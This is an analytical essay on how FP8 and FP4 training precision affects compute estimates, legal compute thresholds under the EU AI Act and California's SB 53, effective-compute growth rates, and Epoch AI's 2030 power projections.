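Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of training compute by its estimate of chip-hours gives 565 teraFLOPS per chip. That is 57 per cent of the H100's BF16 peak, or 29 per cent of its FP8 peak. Epoch AI's usual range for utilisation is 30 to 50 per cent, so the BF16 figure is above the range and the FP8 figure is just below it. Utilisation is normally lower in FP8, so the FP8 figure looks more plausible, but this is only weak evidence that xAI used FP8. Epoch AI based both estimates largely on vague public statements by xAI, and it derived the chip-hours by scaling up from Grok 3.

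An estimate from chip-hours alone, assuming 40 per cent utilisation, gives 3.5 × 10^26 operations with the BF16 peak rate and 7.0 × 10^26 with the FP8 peak rate. If FP8 made training 1.3 times as fast as BF16, as in some tests on the H100, an FP8 run would total about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At that speedup, whether the run used FP8 or BF16 changes the estimate by about 30 per cent. The estimate doubles only if one uses the FP8 peak rate without lowering the assumed utilisation.

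### Legal thresholds

The main legal thresholds for AI models are raw operation counts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU law, providers of general-purpose models should count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Providers may use either of the two methods above, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

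Assuming the wrong format could put an estimate outside that margin. In NVIDIA's measurements, FP8 training performed 32 per cent more operations per second than BF16 training, so an FP8 estimate based on BF16 speeds would fall just outside it. An estimate that doubled the peak rate but left the utilisation unchanged would be much further off.

The guidelines base the hardware method on a chip's "peak theoretical performance" but don't specify the number format. One of their worked examples uses the H100's BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOPS and 50 per cent utilisation to get 6.5 × 10^23 operations from 370,000 GPU-hours. Using the FP8 peak at the same utilisation would give 1.3 × 10^24.

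Operations also count equally regardless of precision outside pretraining. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the European Commission wants the compute total to include the operations used to generate it, even for samples the developer discarded. An operation used to generate that data in FP4 therefore adds as much to the total as a training operation in BF16.

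Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 mentions integer operations. Read literally, the EU Act's limit on floating-point operations might not cover training in a 4-bit integer format, although the Commission's phrase "all operations" suggests that it does.

Raw counts are useful to regulators because a developer can't lower them by choosing a shorter format. But they treat an FP8 or FP4 model as equal to a BF16 model trained with the same number of operations, even though it is worse. In the cluster example, 80 days of training produces 8.1 × 10^25 operations in BF16, which is below California's threshold, and 1.06 × 10^26 in FP8, which is above it. After correcting for quality, the FP8 run is worth 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The FP4 run is also over the threshold in raw operations, at 1.28 × 10^26, even though with the larger loss of quality its model is no better than the BF16 one.

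These errors count a few models just below the threshold as above it, but they don't exclude any that belong. They also don't affect whether a run far above the threshold is counted. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Even if a mistaken format had doubled its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26, the correct figure would be 2.3 × 10^26, which is still above the threshold.

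*Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also argues that there is little need to correct for precision, because a 32-bit model is only marginally better than a 16-bit one at an equal number of operations. That comparison doesn't cover FP4, where the gap can be much larger.

For models with 1-bit weights, however, *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that the formula 6ND might shrink to 0.16ND. It bases this on BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions. According to BitNet's published energy figures, a multiplication and an addition together use 7.66 picojoules in FP16 and 0.20 picojoules in BitNet. The paper divides the 6 by the ratio of these two figures, about 38.

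This would measure energy instead of counting operations. A run of 10^26 operations by the usual formula would count as only 2.7 × 10^24 and fall below the EU threshold, however capable the model was. This approach also conflicts with the Commission's rule, under which adding two low-precision numbers still counts as one operation.

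## What lower precision adds to effective-compute growth

Moving a training run from BF16 to FP8 probably multiplies its effective compute by about 1.2, and moving from FP8 to FP4 adds perhaps another 10 per cent. Frontier training compute grows almost fivefold a year, so these gains make up only a few per cent of overall growth.

### Net gains for each step

The table collects the estimates from the earlier sections. The quality factor is the share of effective compute that remains after the loss in model quality, so the net gain is the speed ratio times this factor.

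| Step | Evidence | Speed ratio | Quality factor | Net gain | Both from one study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP8 | Ling Team, 1T parameters | 1.15 | 0.94–0.96 | 1.08–1.10 | Yes |
| BF16 to FP8 | Narayan and colleagues, 1B–13B | 1.25–1.33 | 0.81–0.85 | 1.01–1.13 | Yes |
| BF16 to FP8 | Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 8B | 1.36–1.40 | about 1 | 1.36–1.40 | Yes |
| BF16 to FP8 | NVIDIA (speed), Mishra and colleagues (quality) | 1.32 | 0.86–1.00 | 1.14–1.32 | No |
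| FP8 to FP4 | Castro and colleagues | 1.8 | 0.60 | 1.08 | Yes |
| FP8 to FP4 | NVIDIA (speed), *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (quality) | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.76 | No |
| FP8 to FP4 | The same, with the last 18% of training in BF16 | 1.09 | about 1 | 1.09 | No |
| FP8 to FP4 | NVIDIA (speed), Agrusa and colleagues (quality) | 1.20 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.83–0.94 | No |
| FP8 to FP4 | NVIDIA (speed), Nemotron 3 Ultra (quality) | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.08 | No |
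| BF16 to FP4 | Hu, NVFP4 with four BF16 blocks | 1.44 | 0.77 | 1.10 | Yes |
| BF16 to FP4 | Hu, MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 0.52 | 1.03 | Yes |

Rows that mix studies need the most caution, because the safeguards that protect quality in FP4 also slow training. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) measured both effects on an 8-billion-parameter hybrid model in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*. With NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe, one GB200 GPU processed 3,212 tokens per second in the forward and backward passes. Removing the Hadamard transform and moving the remaining BF16 layers to FP4 raised this by 21 per cent, to 3,894. But after 189 billion tokens, the training loss was 7.8 per cent above BF16, compared with 3.6 per cent for the NVFP4 recipe. Pairing the faster speed with the smaller gap would overstate the net gain by 21 per cent.

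This risk is milder for the mixed FP4 rows, because they combine speed figures from NVIDIA's dense 8-billion-parameter model with quality figures from hybrid or mixture-of-experts models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) notes that earlier work on NVFP4 pretraining simulated the format, so that work has no matching speed figure.

Rows marked "Yes" in the last column can still be inexact. Castro and colleagues timed single layers of large models but fitted the quality factor to models with 30 million parameters. Hu's quality factors and those in the mixed FP4 rows depend on an estimate, from a single comparison, that closing one percentage point of loss gap takes 36 per cent more tokens.

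Hu and colleagues' 3.6 per cent gap is also far above the roughly 1.5 per cent that NVIDIA reported for the same model design. Their gap on held-out text was 2.1 per cent, which would give a quality factor of 0.53 and a net gain over FP8 of only 0.63. Their experiment was shorter than NVIDIA's, used different data and had one run per recipe. They also had to resume the NVFP4 run halfway through, which restarted its data order, so rounding may not explain the whole gap.

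Benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal a quality penalty of the size that matters here, and a table based on them would make lower precision look much better. NVIDIA tested three pairings of model and dataset on four benchmarks each, and the twelve scores average 62.3 in BF16, 62.3 in MXFP8 and 62.4 in NVFP4.

### Low, middle and high cases

For FP8, the low case is 1.08, the lower figure for Ling-1T. The middle case is 1.19, which is NVIDIA's speed ratio of 1.32 multiplied by a quality factor of 0.90. The high case is 1.40, the fastest result of Hernández-Cano and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter models matched the BF16 loss over a short run.

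Several estimates for FP4 are below 1, but a developer who notices the loss can stay in FP8, so the low case is 1.00. The middle case is 1.09, from the 12-billion-parameter model that finished training in BF16. The high case is 1.28, assuming FP4 accounts for the whole 42 per cent improvement in NVIDIA's MLPerf result and using the quality factor of 0.90 from Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Multiplying the gains from the two steps gives a total gain over BF16 of 1.08× in the low case, 1.30× in the middle case and 1.79× in the high case. It would be 4× if each halving of the bits doubled effective compute. Multiplying is valid only if both steps refer to the same FP8 run. They roughly do in the middle case, because NVIDIA compared the FP4 model with an actual FP8 model. The high case has to assume that FP8 loses no quality.

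### The gain as an annual rate

A gain of G spread evenly over T years adds G^(1/T) − 1 a year. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, the gain's size relative to that growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

ln G / (T · ln g)

Logarithms are the right scale because growth factors multiply. A year of fivefold growth followed by a year of 1.04-fold growth gives 5.2-fold growth overall, and the logarithm of each factor measures its contribution.

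Four years is a reasonable value for T, since Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to spread. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a value of 4.8 for g, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.1 to 5.6.

| Case | FP8 gain | Per year | Relative to compute growth | FP4 gain | Per year | Relative to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
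| Low | 1.08 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 1.19 | 4.4% | 2.8% | 1.09 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| High | 1.40 | 8.8% | 5.4% | 1.28 | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Full doubling | 2.00 | 18.9% | 11.0% | 2.00 | 18.9% | 11.0% |

Even a full doubling would be about a ninth of the growth in training compute. The uncertainty about how fast compute is growing is much larger than FP8's contribution. In the middle case, FP8 adds 4.4 per cent a year, while the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for compute growth is 37 per cent above the bottom.

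These annual rates describe a field in which developers switch at different times. A single developer gets the whole gain in the first run that uses the new format and no further gain in later runs. If the field took two years to switch instead of four, the middle case would be 9.1 per cent a year for those two years.

Lower precision will account for a slightly larger share of growth if other sources of growth weaken. Part of the 4.8-fold annual growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI projects will reach one year around March 2029. For runs of a fixed length, compute grows 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, FP4's share of growth in the middle case would rise from 1.4 to 1.9 per cent.

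The table describes pretraining, and reinforcement learning may gain less. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) reports that a full step took 506 seconds in BF16 and 452 in MXFP8, a 12 per cent gain in throughput. Generating the answers took 24 per cent less time, but updating the model, the longest part of the step, took only 9 per cent less. Computing probabilities under a reference model stayed in BF16 and took as long as before. Before subtracting any loss of quality, the overall gain is close to the low case for pretraining.

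### Counting the gain once

Forecasters usually split progress into growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is the effective compute that each unit of compute provides. Lower precision can appear in either one, depending on how the forecaster counts operations. For the middle FP8 case, with the same chips and the same training time, three conventions give:

| How compute is counted | Change in compute | Change in algorithmic efficiency | Product |
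|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Operations weighted by bits | 0.66 | 1.80 | 1.19 |
| The chips' BF16 capacity | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

When compute is measured by raw counts, the extra speed appears as more compute, and the loss of quality appears as slower algorithmic progress. Over four years, FP8 adds 7.2 per cent a year to compute and takes 2.6 per cent a year off algorithmic efficiency.

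If a forecaster weights operations by their bit width, switching to a lower-precision format reduces measured compute and looks like a large algorithmic improvement. If the forecaster instead measures compute by what the chips could do in BF16, the switch leaves measured compute unchanged, and the whole net gain counts as algorithmic progress.

Any of these conventions gives the right total as long as both columns use it. Suppose a forecaster takes compute growth from raw operation counts but measures algorithmic progress as the fall in chip-hours needed to reach a given loss on the same hardware. The second number already includes FP8's speed, so multiplying the two counts the speed-up twice. This gives 1.32 × 1.19 = 1.57 and raises the apparent gain from 4.4 to 11.9 per cent a year.

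Combining raw compute with bit-weighted efficiency is worse, because it gives 1.32 × 1.80 = 2.38, exactly twice the true gain, or 24 per cent a year. The opposite mistake, combining bit-weighted compute with raw efficiency, gives 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.59, which makes a useful format appear to cut effective compute by two-fifths.

An estimate of algorithmic progress fitted to raw compute counts, such as those in Epoch AI's model database, already includes FP8's quality penalty, so subtracting the penalty again would count it twice. Adding a bonus for FP8's speed would also be double counting if the compute trend comes from the same database. The bonus is appropriate only in a forecast that starts from hardware, using a trend in chips or power at a fixed precision.

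### Why the gain doesn't continue

Precision can fall only a few more times, so the gains from lowering it can't continue at an annual rate indefinitely. Extending the middle FP8 rate of 4.4 per cent for 20 years would give a 2.4-fold gain, more than the high-case gain from FP8 and FP4 together.

Below 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. Current hardware offers no speed-up for either, because the formats that *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists for Blackwell's matrix units stop at 4 bits. A chip maker could add a 2-bit format, but the fitted laws suggest that developers would lose by using it. QuEST's models had an eff_N of 0.70 at 4 bits and 0.16 at 2 bits. If 2-bit arithmetic trained twice as fast and rounding the backward pass did no further damage, the net multiplier relative to 4-bit training would be 2 × 0.16/0.70, or 0.46. At 3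 bits, with speed inversely proportional to the number of bits, it would be 0.82.

Those figures come from small models, and better rounding methods could raise them, as happened at 4 bits. But better rounding can't raise the limit set by Amdahl's law, because lower precision speeds up only part of the training step. NVIDIA's measured speeds imply that this limit is 1.96 times the speed of BF16. NVFP4 already reaches 1.59 times, so future formats could be at most 23 per cent faster than NVFP4 unless the rest of the training step also gets faster.

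### Projections to 2030

Some published projections apply FP8's full peak ratio. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 5,000 times as large as the run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That model trained on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment.

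The projection then divides the factor of 5,000 by three reductions in power. Chips are expected to become 4 times as energy-efficient, FP8 to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts.

The factor of 2 for FP8 is the ratio of the H100's peak rates. Replacing it with measured values, and leaving everything else alone, gives:

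| Factor for FP8 | Basis | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Peak ratio | 5.7 GW |
| 1.32 | NVIDIA's measured speed ratio | 8.6 GW |
| 1.19 | Net gain, middle case | 9.5 GW |
| 1.08 | Net gain, low case | 10.5 GW |

The right row depends on whether the goal is a number of operations or a level of model quality. Epoch AI's target is a raw count of operations, so the measured speed ratio applies, and the run needs 8.6 gigawatts. Matching the quality of a BF16 run of 2 × 10^29 operations would take 9.5 gigawatts. Both figures assume that a chip draws as much power in FP8 as in BF16.

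Epoch AI estimates that the best-supplied US company could put about 8 gigawatts into a single distributed run by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45. The correction raises the power requirement from below that central estimate to slightly above it, still far below 45 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4 times a year, a shortfall by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 delays the projection by about four months.

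This projection may contain another double count. The fourfold gain in chip efficiency extends a historical trend of 1.28 times a year. If that trend partly reflects past moves to shorter formats, extending it already assumes more such moves, and the separate factor for FP8 counts one of them again.

Quoting all chips in one format avoids most of these problems. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay that projects frontier training systems, uses BF16 for each generation. By its figures, the raw compute of a frontier system grows about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Quoting the final system at its FP8 peak would have doubled the four-year growth and raised the annual rate to 4.2. Adding only the middle-case net gain would instead give a rate of 3.7.

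The essay does use the full doubling in one place, where the estimate for the training runs of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 is possibly 3 × 10^26 operations in BF16, or about twice as many in FP8. With a measured speed ratio of 1.32, the FP8 count would be 4 × 10^26 rather than 6 × 10^26.

### What the speed ratio leaves out

The cases above may be too pessimistic about FP4, because training recipes can keep improving long after the chips arrive. With a loss gap of 1.5 per cent, NVFP4 has a net gain over FP8 of 0.76×. If better recipes closed the gap without slowing training, the net gain on the same chips would rise to 1.20×. That improvement, a factor of 1.59, is larger than the gain from FP8 in the high case.

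Better training methods have already recovered some of the effective compute lost to lower precision. Agrusa and colleagues reduced the gap of their mixture-of-experts model by 0.36 points, which is equivalent to about 12 per cent more effective compute at the estimated rate of 36 per cent more tokens per point. The largest single improvement came from introducing MS-EDEN rounding for gradients and a better choice of scale factors for the other tensors in the backward pass. In a separate test, redrawing the random patterns more often removed another 0.028 points, equivalent to less than 1 per cent more effective compute.

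The forward pass can also be improved. NVIDIA's recipe shares one scale factor across each 16-by-16 square of weights. Panferov and colleagues calculated that this gives a squared error of 0.0124 on normally distributed numbers. Using one scale per block of 16 numbers, and choosing the better of two candidates for each block, cuts the error to 0.0076.

A small hardware change could also help. NVFP4's scale factors are 8-bit numbers with a sign bit, although a scale factor is never negative. Hu and colleagues tested a format, UE5M3, that uses that bit for the exponent instead, which raises the largest scale factor from 448 to 61,440. With the rest of NVIDIA's recipe unchanged, the held-out loss with UE5M3 was 1.1 per cent above BF16, compared with 2.1 per cent for NVFP4.

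Hu and colleagues also trained a UE5M3 model without the Hadamard transform or the BF16 layers. Removing these had made NVFP4 21 per cent faster but badly damaged its loss. The UE5M3 model's final loss was 1.9 per cent above BF16's, slightly better than the full NVFP4 recipe's. A chip with native UE5M3 support might therefore offer most of the 21 per cent speedup without reducing quality relative to that recipe. Blackwell doesn't support UE5M3, so they simulated it, and their speed test left out communication between GPUs and the optimiser's work.

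However, training recipes can only recover the quality lost to rounding. Once a low-precision model matches the same model trained in BF16, the net gain equals the speed ratio, and better rounding can't increase it. Recipes may also fail to reach that point. When Agrusa and colleagues tested backward-pass methods, the loss gap grew throughout training with every method, and they suspect that some layers need more precision than FP4 can represent.

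The speed ratio of 1.59 that NVIDIA measured for NVFP4 already includes the benefit of a larger micro-batch, which weakens the case for counting memory savings separately. Most of those savings have to come from activations, because lower precision saves little memory on the model itself. In every format, the FP32 master weights and two sets of optimiser statistics take 12 bytes per parameter. BF16 gradients take another 2 and BF16 weights another 2, for a total of 16. FP8 training stores two 1-byte copies of each weight, so its total is also 16, and NVFP4 lowers the total only to about 14.5.

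Lower precision can increase memory use. In the reinforcement-learning test, *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* reports that peak memory for the model being trained was 75 gibibytes in MXFP8, compared with 60 in BF16.

The energy savings from lower precision also overlap with the speed-up. Castro and colleagues note that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit multiplication on a B200 can nearly double throughput and cut energy roughly in half. If that means energy per operation, a chip doing twice as many operations at half the energy each draws the same power as before, and it uses less electricity per token only because it processes tokens faster. Low precision saves more energy than the speed-up accounts for only if the chip's average power falls, for example because it spends less of each step on multiplication. By Epoch AI's figures, a data centre provides 1,700 watts for each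 H100, of which the chip itself accounts for 700. If the chip's average draw fell by a fifth, total power would fall by about 8 per cent, and the 8.6 gigawatts in the projection would become 7.9.
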